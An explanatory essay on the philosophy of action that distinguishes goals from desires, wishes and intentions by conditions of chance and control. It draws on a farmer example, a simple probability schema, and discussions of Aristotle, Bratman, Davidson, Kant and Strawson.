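# What separates a goal from a mere desire: chance and control in formal models of agency

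## What is the difference between wanting something and having it as a goal?

A goal is an outcome that an agent aims to bring about. People want many things that they do not aim at, such as good weather or a different past. Philosophers of action, decision theorists and computer scientists who design artificial agents have no generally accepted definition of a goal, but two conditions recur in their accounts of what makes a desire a goal. The outcome must have some chance of happening, and the agent must be able to affect whether it does. Researchers disagree about how much chance and influence a goal requires, and about whether meeting these conditions depends on the facts or on the agent's beliefs.

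A farmer might want four things. She wants rain tomorrow, which has a probability of 0.3 whatever she does. She wants her cut hay under cover by dark, which has a probability of 0.9 if she works at it and 0.05 if she doesn't, since a neighbour might do it for her. She wants to win the lottery, which has a probability of one in ten million if she buys a ticket and zero if she doesn't. And she wants her father, who died before she took over the farm, to have seen her run it, which is impossible. In ordinary speech she wants all four, but only getting the hay under cover is clearly a goal of hers.

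### Desire, wish, goal and intention

A desire is any state of wanting something to be the case, whether or not the person can do anything about it. Philosophers group desires with cravings, preferences and purposes as "pro attitudes", or attitudes in favour of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a dispute over what a desire is, which affects how many desires the farmer has. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This fits her desire about the hay, but it is hard to apply to her desire that her father had seen the farm, because she believes that nothing she could do would make that true. The encyclopedia gives other difficult cases, such as a desire that pi be a rational number and a desire never to have been born. Defenders of the theory can reply that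 these are only wishes, or that the disposition exists even here, though reasonable people are unlikely to act on it. On a rival theory, the farmer desires whatever she would be pleased to find true and displeased to find false, so all four of her desires count. The broad sense of the word is more useful for comparing desires with goals, since the action-based theory already builds part of the difference into desire itself.

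A wish is a desire for something that the person thinks is impossible or beyond her influence. The farmer's desire about her father is a wish, and so is her desire for rain, if she knows she cannot affect the weather.

In *Where do goals come from*, a paper on how robots could develop their own goals, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of world states that an agent "desires to achieve as a result of its own action". An agent can't bring about a sunny day by acting, so they call the desire for one a wish. They define a goal as a set of states because many details don't matter to the agent. For example, a farmer who wants the hay covered is equally satisfied with a blue or a green tarpaulin. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, wanted artificial agents to derive their goals from preferences, and he also excludes the weather. An agent might prefer that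 it not rain, but it has no control over rain, and "to call this a goal is unreasonable". Rolf and Asada also exclude open-ended improvement, such as increasing one's reward, because no particular state would count as having achieved it. By their standard, a farmer can have the goal of getting the hay under cover by dark, but not of making the farm better. This exclusion has nothing to do with chance or control, so even accounts that impose both conditions may include others.

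An intention is a commitment to act in a certain way or to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits the philosopher Michael Bratman, among others, with emphasising that an intention involves commitment and is more than the strongest desire. People usually intend to do something, such as go home, and a person who intends that the hay be dry generally intends to make it so. At three o'clock the farmer may have the hay as a goal while still deciding whether to move it herself or ring the neighbour. Once she has decided to move it herself, she intends to do so.

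Authors do not all use these words the same way. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) trace the passage from "a mere desire to a proper intention", which fits the definitions above. But in his later paper *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, Castelfranchi calls a desire "just a kind of goal", which makes "goal" the broader term. A disagreement about whether the farmer has rain as a goal can therefore be a disagreement about vocabulary.

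### How to measure chance and control

Logicians describe what an agent believes and wants using possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, with every detail settled. In one world it rains tomorrow and the hay is dry, and in another it rains and the hay is ruined. The statement that it rains tomorrow corresponds to the set of worlds in which it does, and Boutilier explains that a goal corresponds to the set of worlds that satisfy it. A probability distribution divides a total weight of 1 among the worlds. The probability of rain is the combined weight of the worlds where it rains, and an outcome that occurs in no world has probability 0.

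Judging chance and control requires a separate probability for each action the agent could take. $P_a(X)$ is the probability that outcome X would have if the agent did *a*, with everything *a* does not affect held fixed.

The probability that X would have if she did *a* can differ from the probability of X given the news that she has done *a*. In one of Boutilier's examples, a man who expects rain sets his office thermostat high before he goes home. A robot that finds the thermostat high has some evidence of rain, but it would not make rain more likely by turning the dial. Suppose that the farmer takes in her washing on evenings when the sky looks bad, and that rain follows 60 per cent of those evenings and 20 per cent of the others. A passer-by who saw her empty clothes line would have some evidence of rain tomorrow. But if she cleared the line this evening, the probability of rain would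 stay at 0.3. She has no control over the weather, but anyone who measured her control by subtracting 0.2 from 0.6 would credit her with a good deal of it.

With these probabilities in hand, the best chance of an outcome is the highest probability that any available action would give it. Its control is that highest probability minus the lowest:

$$\text{best}(X) = \max_a P_a(X)$$

$$\text{control}(X) = \max_a P_a(X) - \min_a P_a(X)$$

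In the general schema, then, X is a goal for an agent if she desires X, best(X) is at least some threshold *t*, and control(X) is greater than some minimum *m*. The schema summarises a family of accounts and is not any one author's definition. Some accounts leave out one of the conditions, and others measure control differently.

| What the farmer wants | Highest probability | Lowest probability | Best chance | Control |
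|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hay under cover by dark | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Lottery win | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Her father to have seen the farm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose *t* is 0.1 and *m* is 0, so that any amount of control is enough. Her desire about the hay passes both tests, and her desire about her father fails both. The chance of rain is three times *t*, but she has no control over it. Buying a lottery ticket gives her a little control over whether she wins, but her best chance is only a millionth of *t*. Chance and control are therefore separate conditions, and an account that imposes only one will sort her desires differently from one that imposes both.

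Chance and control are not fully independent, though. An outcome can be certain yet wholly outside the agent's control, as tomorrow's sunrise is, but an agent cannot have control over an outcome that has no chance of happening. Control is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, and the lowest is never below 0, so control can never exceed the highest. Requiring that the outcome be possible therefore adds nothing to a control condition, because anything the agent can influence is already possible. A numerical threshold for chance can exclude further cases only if it is higher than the minimum for control. Had *m* been 0.01, the lottery would have failed on control as well, and the threshold would have made no difference to any of the four cases.

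The schema also evaluates each outcome separately. If the nearest shop that sells tickets is an hour's drive away, the farmer may be unable to both buy a ticket and get the hay in before dark. With a generous enough threshold, both outcomes would still count as goals, because each has its best chance under a different action open to her. *Intentionality*, a set of lecture slides on goals and intentions, requires consistency among the desires that an agent has chosen, which are its intentions. On that view, the farmer can have both goals but should not intend both.

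### Where the accounts differ

A formal model can require an agent to believe that a goal is possible, or to give it some minimum probability. *The role of goals in belief selection* reports that in the work of Cohen and Levesque, who built an early and influential logic of intention, an agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it or that it no longer can. This rule sets no minimum probability, so a farmer with a lottery ticket could keep aiming at the jackpot until the draw. If her chance of winning is one in ten million, any higher threshold would rule out that goal, but whoever sets the threshold has to explain why it should be 0.1 and not 0.05.

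Accounts also differ over whether a goal depends on the actual chance of success or on the agent's estimate of it. Suppose the farmer's tarpaulins burned last night and she has not heard. She believes she has a 0.9 chance of getting the hay under cover, but her actual chance is close to zero. If goals depend on the actual chance, getting the hay under cover is not one of hers, which makes it hard to explain why she is walking to the field. If they depend on her estimate, it remains a goal until she learns of the fire. Using the agent's estimate also has the odd consequence that a farmer who thinks ringing the church bell brings rain can have rain as a goal, because she has perceived control over the weather, meaning influence that she believes she has. That seems the right description of someone who rings the bell for the sake of her crops, even though the effort is wasted.

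Castelfranchi and Paglieri's model depends on what the agent believes. As *Intentionality* summarises it, the agent can pursue a desire only after assessing whether the outcome is impossible and whether it will come about by itself. In the schema, an impossible outcome has a best chance of 0. An outcome that is sure to come about by itself has a lowest probability of 1, which leaves no room for control. Boutilier's model also leans towards belief, since treating something as controllable means believing that one can typically bring it about. An agent that discovers otherwise when it starts to plan has to abandon the goal and derive another.

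The remaining choice is whether to require chance, control, or both. If chance alone mattered, then at a threshold of 0.1 the farmer would have rain as a goal, which few people would accept. A control condition alone gives the expected result that rain is not the farmer's goal. Rolf and Asada's definition is close to this, since it requires the outcome to result from the agent's own action and doesn't mention probability. Whether control is enough depends mostly on whether one thinks winning the lottery can be a goal.

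### Aristotle on wish and choice

The contrast is much older than the formal models. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes choice from appetite, anger, opinion and wish. He thinks wish comes closest to choice but ranges more widely. A person can wish for something impossible, such as immortality, but would seem silly if she claimed to choose it. She can also wish for things that her own efforts could not bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory. She can choose only what she thinks she could bring about herself, and Aristotle ends by describing choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

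The farmer's desires fit this scheme fairly well. Aristotle says that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, and that nobody deliberates about the solstices or "droughts and rains". Her desire about her father fits his remark in Book VI that nothing past is an object of choice. No one chooses to have sacked Troy, because what has happened cannot be undone.

Aristotle's distinction between wish and choice does not quite match the one between desire and goal. He says we wish for ends, such as health, and choose the acts that will bring them about. Health meets the conditions of chance and control for most people, so by the schema it can be a goal, yet Aristotle puts it under wish. A modernised translation, *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, even has him say that wish is "for a goal". The nearest thing in Aristotle to the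 passage from desire to goal is his account of deliberation. People take an end for granted and look for ways to reach it. If they run into an impossibility, as when they need money and cannot get it, they give up the search, and if the thing appears possible they try to do it. By "possible" he means what our own efforts might bring about, including our friends' efforts, since those start with us. This definition makes chance and control a single condition, which the farmer meets when she rings her neighbour about the hay.

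He is less definite about whether an outcome must actually be in a person's power or whether the person need only believe it is. He says that people choose what they *think* they could bring about, but a few lines later he says that choice relates to what *is* in their power. He also doesn't say how much influence a person must have over an outcome, so it is unclear how to classify winning the lottery. He counts finding treasure among the chance events that nobody deliberates about, because our efforts do not bring it about. But a farmer who digs is more likely to find treasure than one who stays indoors, just as a farmer with a lottery ticket is more likely to win than one without. The farmer with a ticket can pursue the jackpot if such a slight difference is enough to put winning in her power. Otherwise, she can only wish for it.

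## Can a goal be something the agent thinks improbable or impossible?

Someone with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning a lottery might say that she hopes to win, or even that she is trying to win, but it would sound strange if she said that she intended to. These words seem to differ in how much confidence they require. Philosophers of action have debated this mostly for intentions. Some hold that a person who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. Others think it is enough that she has not ruled it out, and a few think that she can intend even what she believes impossible. The dispute matters for goals because a person may be able to aim at an outcome without intending it.

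### Does intending something require believing that it will happen?

Paul Grice, Harman and Velleman all thought that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. One reason is that it sounds odd to say that one intends to do something but might not do it, as Grice observed in a 1971 lecture, "Intention and Uncertainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that belief would explain the oddness. If intending to go to a concert includes believing that one will go, a speaker who adds that she may not go is taking back part of what she has just expressed. People also state intentions and predictions in the same form of words, so "I am going to move the hay" could be either.

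Planning gives another reason to think that intending to do something includes believing that you will do it. Once the farmer intends to move the hay this afternoon, she treats the afternoon as taken. She turns down a lift to town and works out what the job requires. If her intention includes the belief that she will move the hay, the ordinary standards for beliefs explain much of this. Suppose she believes that she will move the hay and that she can't do so without fuelling the tractor, but has no belief that she will fuel it. She has missed an obvious consequence of her beliefs. She also can't rationally intend both to move the hay and to spend the whole afternoon in town, because she would then hold two beliefs that can't both be true. But these standards show only why she should *believe* that she will fuel the tractor, not yet why she should *intend* to.

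Philosophers who accept the belief requirement disagree about how closely intention and belief are connected. Velleman and Kieran Setiya identify intentions with beliefs about what one will do, while others hold only that an intention entails such a belief. Clark draws this contrast in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* and defends a version of the second position. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold instead that to intend to do something is simply to believe that one will do it, on the basis of reasoning about what to do.

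When the farmer decides at three o'clock to move the hay, she may have had no evidence beforehand that she would move it, so it is unclear where her belief that she will do so comes from. Grice thought that if deciding meant forming a belief without such evidence, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". On his account, she wills to move the hay, then infers that she will move it from the state of her will and what she knows of her abilities. Harman and Velleman thought that she needs no prior evidence if she knows that the belief will be true once she has formed it. Critics reply that this would let a man at the edge of a chasm believe that he can leap it, on the ground that the belief will enable him to.

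On either account, the relevant chance is the outcome's chance after the agent has decided. For the farmer that is 0.9, even if a neighbour who saw her hesitate would have put it at 0.5 or less.

### The man with the carbon paper

Donald Davidson gave the best-known counterexample to the belief requirement. A man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible copies through carbon paper. He doubts that the pressure will reach the bottom of the stack, so he does not believe that he is making ten. If all ten turn out legible, he still seems to have made them intentionally, since he wanted to make ten and succeeded by the method he was using.

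The case counts against the belief requirement only if a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it, an assumption that Bratman (1984) calls the Simple View in *Two Faces of Intention*. On this view, the man intended to make ten copies without believing that he would. But a philosopher can keep the belief requirement by rejecting the Simple View and saying that the man made ten copies intentionally without intending to. The example therefore shows only that at least one of the two claims is false.

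Harman and Velleman instead held that the man intended only to *try* to make ten copies. David Pears and Hugh McCann objected that he would then have done everything he intended even if only seven copies came out, which is surely not how he would see it. The answer also makes the belief requirement very easy to meet. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that anyone who tries to try to do something is already trying to do it, so an attempt to try cannot fail. If an intention to succeed becomes an intention to try whenever success is in doubt, people can nearly always believe that they will do what they intend.

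The exceptions are people who doubt that they will get as far as trying. Bratman describes himself as intending to stop at the bookstore on the way home, while knowing that he becomes absent-minded once he is on his bicycle. He might forget about the bookstore and never try to stop there, so he believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't.

The philosopher Michael Thompson's work suggests another defence, based on how people describe unfinished actions. "She is crossing the road" can be true even if a car hits her and she never reaches the other side. Similarly, the man with the carbon paper may know that he is making ten copies while doubting that all ten will come out. This defence is plausible for an action already under way, but it is harder to apply to the bookstore case, because the cyclist doubts whether he will stop at all.

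Pears and Setiya allowed belief to come in degrees. On Setiya's version, a person who forms an intention becomes more confident of the outcome than she would otherwise be. The man with the carbon paper passes this test if he assigns a probability of 0.4 to making ten copies when he sets out to make them and 0.1 when he writes normally. This requirement is close to a control condition, because the agent must think her intention makes the outcome more likely.

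But partial belief explains less than full belief did. If the man gives himself a probability of only 0.4, it should not sound odd for him to say that he intends to make ten copies but might not. Partial belief also wouldn't explain what is wrong with intending two incompatible things, because the farmer could consistently give a probability of 0.4 to spending the whole afternoon on the hay and 0.4 to spending it in town.

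The evidence from language is also less one-sided than Grice's example suggests. *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) examines what people express when they say "I will probably go to the store". A speaker who says this seems to have some kind of plan without believing that she will go. The paper concludes that at least one of two popular claims must be false: that intending to do something implies believing one will do it, and that intending to do something commits one to doing it.

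### Consistency instead of belief

Bratman has a weaker requirement than belief, which is that a person's intentions fit together into a plan consistent with her beliefs. He thinks that people form intentions about the future largely to coordinate their own activities over time and to coordinate with one another. A plan is of little use for this unless the planner could carry out all of it if her beliefs were true. Desires don't have to fit together in this way. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he couldn't do both.

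For Bratman, consistency is a standard of rationality that a person's intentions can violate. A cyclist convinced that he would not stop at a bookstore could still intend to stop, but he would normally be irrational. Davidson held the stricter view that nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible, so a person convinced that the bookstore had burned down could not intend to shop there.

Bratman's standard also involves consistency with the agent's beliefs, not only possibility. The farmer knows that her lottery ticket could win. If she believes that it will lose, a plan in which it wins conflicts with her beliefs, and she would be irrational to intend to win. If she believes only that it will almost certainly lose, there is no conflict. So whether she can rationally intend to win depends on whether being 99.99999 per cent sure of losing amounts to believing that she will lose, which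 is disputed.

Bratman rejects the seemingly simpler requirement that the agent think success more likely than not, because he thinks a person who can rationally intend each of two things should be able to intend both together. Suppose the farmer gives herself a probability of 0.7 of covering the hay and 0.7 of mending the pump, and that neither job affects the other. Her probability of doing both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Under this requirement, she could rationally intend each job but not both, even though doing both is her plan for the day. Any threshold below 1 has the same problem, because two independent outcomes that each only just reach it will fall below it in combination.

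Requiring consistency does not fully solve this problem. A person with forty intentions for the coming week might reasonably believe that she will fail to carry out at least one of them. Her full set of intentions then conflicts with her beliefs, though telling her to drop any of them would be bad advice. Bratman says that intentions should be consistent with beliefs "other things equal", which allows for her case but does not explain why it should be an exception.

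### Aiming at two targets and hitting at most one

Bratman's most influential argument uses three cases about video games. In the first, he guides a "missile" towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits the target in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. In the second, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He misses target 2 but still hits target 1 intentionally.

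In the third case, he knows that the two machines are linked. If he is about to hit both targets at once, the machines shut down, so he can hit either target but not both. Hitting either one earns a reward. He still decides to play both games, because he thinks the extra chance of hitting a target outweighs the risk of a shutdown.

A simple calculation shows when this would be a good decision. Let *p* be the probability that each missile is on course to hit its target. Assume that each missile's course is independent of the other's, and that the machines shut down whenever both are on course. If he plays one game, his chance of a reward is *p*. If he plays both, he gets the reward only when exactly one missile is on course:

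$$P(\text{reward}) = 2p(1-p)$$

Playing both games raises his chance from 0.3 to 0.42 when *p* is 0.3, but lowers it from 0.6 to 0.48 when *p* is 0.6. Playing both is the better choice whenever *p* is below one half, meaning each missile is more likely to miss than to hit.

Suppose that he plays both games and hits target 1. He has hit it intentionally, as in the earlier cases, so according to the Simple View he must have intended to hit it. His attitude towards target 2 was exactly the same, so he must have intended to hit that too. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, so having both intentions would have been irrational. Yet it was reasonable to try both games. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target and that the Simple View is false. The player may have intended to try for each target, to hit each one if he could, or to hit one of the two.

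A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intentionally hit *one of the targets*, but not target 1 in particular. Bratman agrees that this would correctly describe someone who fires a single shot at two targets close together. But the player steers one missile by watching target 1, adjusts its course to keep it on target 1, and stops when he sees that he has hit target 1. A defender might also say that the player has a good practical reason to intend both hits, since that is the best way to get the reward. Bratman replies that the player only has to try for both to get the reward.

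McCann objected that Bratman ends up with too many states of mind. In a later book, Bratman said that the player "endeavours" to hit each target because a "guiding desire" directs his actions. This state is so much like an intention that one might wonder why it isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative that keeps the Simple View by counting guiding desires as intentions and allowing people to have inconsistent intentions when there is enough to gain. The player would then intend to hit both targets, and would have good reason to.

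The philosopher Richard Holton accounts for this kind of hedging with partial intentions. He thinks someone can partly intend each of two competing plans for the same end, just as she can partly believe each of two incompatible things. Someone with overdue library books might plan to return them today, and also plan to renew them online in case he doesn't reach the library. Both plans affect what he does, since he has reason to pack the books and his laptop, but he isn't fully committed to either. Holton also holds that an intention entails at most a partial belief that one will succeed, according to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

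Some philosophers doubt that partial intentions are necessary. The library user could fully intend to pack the books and the laptop, and fully intend to avoid a fine one way or the other. That would explain his packing without a new kind of intention. The reply works less well for the video game, where the player constantly adjusts one hand's movements to target 1 and the other's to target 2. An intention to hit one of the two targets doesn't determine how he should steer either missile.

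However one describes the player's intentions, he is aiming at each of the two targets. If a goal is an outcome that someone aims to bring about, he has two goals that he knows he can't both achieve. A chance condition on goals must therefore apply to each goal separately. With *p* at 0.3, hitting target 1 meets a threshold of 0.1, and so does hitting target 2, but hitting both has no chance. Unlike the farmer, who had time for only the hay or the lottery ticket, the player acts on both goals at once.

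Bratman holds intentions to a stricter standard than goals because people build further plans on them. If a farmer intends to move the hay out of a field this afternoon, she can reasonably promise her neighbour the use of the field tomorrow. She could also have the goal of winning the lottery and buy a ticket every week, but it would be foolish to order a new tractor on the assumption that she will win.

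### Trying what one believes impossible

The video-game player thinks he might hit either target, but Holguín and Lederman argue that people can try to do things even when they are certain they will fail. Someone might push as hard as she can against a brick wall, knowing it won't fall over, for exercise or to prove that she isn't strong enough to topple it. Similarly, a teacher who knows that nobody can trisect a 60-degree angle with only a straightedge and compass can try to do it in front of a class. Unlike her, mathematicians who tried this before anyone had proved it impossible didn't know that their goal was impossible, so they could still meet a chance condition that concerns the agent's beliefs.

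Irving Thalberg discussed cases like the wall in "Intending the Impossible" (1962), as did Kirk Ludwig in "Impossible Doings" (1992). The difficulty is that three plausible claims conflict:

- A person can try to do what she believes impossible.
- A person who tries to do something intends to do it.
- A person can't intend to do what she believes impossible.

As Holguín and Lederman describe the literature, Frederick Adams rejects the first claim, and Thalberg and Ludwig reject the third. Ludwig also accepts the second claim, that trying requires intending, so he must say that the person at the wall intends to push it over. Holguín and Lederman reject the second claim and say that she tries to push the wall over without intending to.

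Adams and others who reject the first claim say that she is only pretending to try, or acting as if she were trying. Holguín and Lederman reply that if the wall unexpectedly fell, it would be strange for her to say that she had only been acting as if she were trying to push it over. And if she was demonstrating the wall's strength to shareholders of the company that builds it, the demonstration would be a fraud if she only pretended to try. They add that we can sensibly tell someone to try as hard as she can to do what everyone knows she can't do, and a person who is trying as hard as she can is trying.

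People asked to lift a rock using only their minds find it easy to try. They stare at it, screw up their faces and imagine it rising. If they are asked to try to lift it while staying still, most people wouldn't know how to start, so it may seem that there are some things we can't even try. Holguín and Lederman think that people don't know how to start only because no method has occurred to them.

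Someone who wants to keep a chance condition on goals can agree that the person is trying to push the wall over but deny that this is her goal, which is instead to get some exercise or to prove a point. Holguín and Lederman's other examples support this reply, since they argue that a person can try to do something without wanting to do it. In one, the wall would crush a priceless work of art if it fell, and the person is willing to push only because she is sure that it won't. In another, where the attempt might succeed, a chess player faces a friend who has a 99 per cent chance of winning. The friend would be devastated to lose, and just as devastated to notice that the player wasn't trying. The kindest thing the player can do is try his best to win, although he doesn't want to win.

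In these cases, the reasons for trying aren't reasons for succeeding. Pushing is good exercise whether or not the wall falls. Holguín and Lederman suggest that when all of a rational person's reasons for trying are also reasons for succeeding, she wants to succeed, intends to succeed and hasn't ruled success out. So one way to tell whether a person's real goal is something else is to ask whether she could get what she wants by trying and failing. A prisoner who shakes the bars of his cell in protest, knowing that they won't break, gets what he wants even though they hold, so breaking them wasn't his goal. A person who pushes a wall to find out whether it will fall also gets what she wants either way, but if she still needs to find out, she doesn't yet believe that it can't fall.

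Some attempts fall in between, as when a person tries to draw a perfect circle by hand to see how close she can get. She knows she won't succeed, but a nearly round circle would please her, so her real goal seems to be to get as close as possible. Rolf and Asada would not count that as a goal, because their definition excludes open-ended improvement. To satisfy it, she would have to decide how round is round enough.

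Desperate attempts are harder to explain away. Suppose a beam has fallen on the farmer's dog. The farmer is convinced that nobody could lift the beam alone, but she tries anyway. If it doesn't move, she has gained nothing that she wanted. She is thinking about the dog and may not have considered how she will feel afterwards, so it is hard to say that her real goal is to have done everything she could. If she gives herself no chance at all, Holguín and Lederman's principle implies that she is irrational or has some further reason for trying. Anyone who requires a goal to be possible in the agent's view must say that freeing the dog is not her goal, even though she is trying to do it.

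More likely, she isn't completely certain. If pressed, she might give herself one chance in a thousand. Trying would then make good sense, since she risks only a sore back and might save the dog. Freeing the dog is her goal if a goal only has to be possible. Requiring a probability of at least 0.1 would rule it out, although it is hard to say what else she is trying to achieve.

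## What is a desire for something one cannot influence?

The farmer who pulls at the beam is at least acting on what she wants. When she wants rain, she can do nothing to bring it about. She may look at the sky ten times a day and feel low when it stays clear, but if she knows she can't affect the weather, she isn't trying to make it rain. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a full desire that she can't act on or some other state that people loosely call wanting. If people can desire only what they think they might affect, a control condition on goals does little to distinguish goals from desires.

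### Wanting as a disposition to act

A person can want something without trying to get it, even if, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote, "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has run out of mangoes and may crave one but still not feel like going to the shop. An action-based theory of desire therefore has to refer to dispositions, which are tendencies that appear only in the right conditions, as sugar dissolves only in liquid. The woman is disposed to get a mango, and would do so if it were less trouble.

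In its simplest form, the theory is that a person desires an outcome if she is disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that someone who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Michael Smith's version avoids that result by requiring a disposition to do what she believes will bring about the outcome. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this version too. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and because he is nervous, the belief itself makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will lead to a double fault, even though he badly wants to avoid one.

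Desires about the weather, the past or mathematics create the opposite problem, because Smith's definition seems to leave them out. The farmer believes that no action is likely to bring rain, so it is trivially true that she takes every action she believes likely to bring it. The same is true of hail. The definition can distinguish her desire for rain from her dread of hail only by considering what she would do if her beliefs were different. For example, she would ring the church bell if a neighbour persuaded her that ringing it brings rain, but not if he persuaded her that it brings hail.

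This works well enough for rain. It is less convincing for the past, since she would have to believe she could now arrange for her father to have seen the farm. It hardly works at all for a mathematician who would like pi to be rational. To believe he could make pi rational, he would have to be badly confused about what a number is, and how someone so confused would behave is poor evidence of what the mathematician wants now. Timothy Schroeder, who uses the example of pi, thinks these desires don't depend on facts about action, including facts about what a person would do if she foolishly believed she could fulfil them.

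### Kant's answer about wishes

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant defined the faculty of desire as a being's power to bring an object about by means of its idea of that object. The farmer uses this power when picturing the hay under cover leads her to move it. A critic objected that mere wishes are desires too, yet nobody produces anything by wishing. Kant replied in a note to the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that the objection proves only that "some of man's desires involve him in self-contradiction" (quoted in Weissman, *Agency*).

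The contradiction is between what a person strives for in wishing and what she knows. Kant thought that the idea of an object makes her strive to produce it even when she knows she can't. As evidence, he mentioned people's prayers to avert disasters they see no way to avoid. A farmer who rings the church bell during a drought, though he no longer believes it will help, would be another example. Kant also explained why people have such useless strivings. We mostly discover our powers by trying them, so if we had to be sure of succeeding before we made any effort, most of our powers would go unused.

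In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguished choice from wish. A person's desire is a choice if she is conscious that she can bring its object about by acting, and a wish otherwise. Like Aristotle's distinction, this one depends on what is in a person's power, but Kant puts both choice and wish under a single faculty of desire. It also depends on how the person sees her abilities. A farmer who could get the hay in by dark, but has too little confidence to realise it, only wishes that it were in. It is harder to classify the desire of a farmer who thinks she can cover the hay because she doesn't know her tarpaulins have burned, since it is unclear from Kant's wording whether a person can be "conscious" of an ability she no longer has.

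His answer fits longing better than it fits calm preferences. Someone in a drought can strain to bring rain even though she knows it's impossible, but a mathematician who would find a rational pi tidier doesn't seem to be straining to do anything.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson tried to separate desire from action completely. In *Mental Reality* (1994), he imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They have thoughts, emotions and beliefs, and are "profoundly interested in the local weather", but they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist's 2018 blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*). They don't even have dispositions to behave. A Watcher might care all morning whether the clouds will clear, and be delighted when they do. If such a creature is conceivable, and if it wants the clouds to clear, then desire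 can't consist in a disposition to act.

The Watchers differ from paralysed people in having no dispositions to act. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that a paralysed person is still an agent, and that part of what frustrates her is having dispositions that don't lead to action. Strawson thought that some actual people might resemble the Watchers, if a brain injury had removed their dispositions to act and left their feelings intact.

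One response, which Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), is to deny that the Watchers desire anything. They hold that a person desires an outcome only if there is at least one kind of act that she does *not* think would be unhelpful in bringing it about. This is a fairly weak requirement, because she need not think that any act would help. A man who has lost his keys and has no idea how to find them can still desire to find them, because he hasn't concluded that nothing he does would help. But someone who thinks it would have been good if Mozart had lived into his late seventies can only wish for this, not desire it, because she knows that nothing she does could have prolonged his life.

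Döring and Eker thus make perceived control a condition on desire. On their view, a farmer who knows that she can't affect the weather doesn't desire rain. For the same reason, they say that nobody can desire what she thinks is already so, since there is nothing left for her to do about it.

Atheist Ethicist objects that desires would then keep vanishing and reappearing. If a compass breaks and someone brings a new one a few minutes later, nobody thinks the magnetic field disappeared in between. Similarly, a person who wants something, gets it and then loses it has probably wanted it throughout. The blog makes this point about desires for what one already has, but it applies equally to control. Suppose the farmer believes in the bell on Monday, stops believing in it on Tuesday and believes in it again on Wednesday. On Döring and Eker's account, she desires rain on Monday and Wednesday but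 only wishes for it on Tuesday. Yet her fields are just as dry on all three days, and she minds just as much. Döring and Eker could say that a lasting concern for her crops underlies both the desire and the wish, but most people would call that concern wanting rain.

The blog's discussion of the Watchers is more favorable to them. Its argument is that we attribute desires to explain and predict what agents do, so we would have no reason to attribute any to creatures that do nothing. It compares the Watchers' desires to a force that another force always cancels out. Such a force might exist, but no observation would give us reason to believe in it. However, this argument is about evidence, and Strawson's example concerns what desire is. A Watcher would presumably know what it felt about the clouds even if no observer could find out.

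Milligan gives another reason to think that people can fully desire what they can't influence. He admits that some cases look too idle to count, such as wanting the sun to shine on a date in the far future. He calls a desire "whimsical" if it is for something that the person can't affect, doesn't value for its own sake and doesn't need for her life to go well. The desire to have a dead person back is not whimsical, because bereaved people want this badly. But grief also makes people do things, such as laying an extra place at table, even though they know it won't bring anyone back, so it is a poor example of desire without any disposition to act.

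An example from friendship is meant to show that a desire can be serious but lead to nothing. Suppose that a man's best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right. Once he understands the paper, he must also want the substance to be water, although he has no interest in planets. His desire has a "borrowed seriousness" because he has it for his friend's sake. He can't do anything to make the substance water, and since he doesn't care about it for its own sake, he has no frustration to work off. He might help his friend publish the paper, but that would only make the theory better known.

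### Would they act if they could?

A defender of the dispositional theory can say instead that the Watchers have desires, because they would act if they could. If a Watcher had legs and could reach a lever that parted the clouds, it would pull the lever. On this view, the Watcher already has the disposition to act and lacks only a body capable of acting.

Milligan asks which changes can count as triggers, the conditions that set off a disposition. Without some limit, everyone would have every disposition. Milligan could, for example, claim to be disposed to create universes, with his transformation into a suitable deity as the trigger. Strawson's limit is that a trigger can't include turning something into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would do so if someone arranged it into an opera-goer.

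The comparison with the chemicals is a little unfair to the reply. A heap of chemicals doesn't care about anything, so the opera-goer's tastes didn't come from it. A Watcher already cares about the weather, and if it gained the ability to move, it would be surprising if it pulled the lever that brought clouds it had always disliked. Its new behaviour would depend on its old attitudes. But that dependence also helps Strawson. If the Watcher would pull the lever *because* it wants sunshine, the desire came first and explains the disposition. Carolyn Morillo argues similarly that ordinary desires explain actions, so they must be distinct from the actions they explain.

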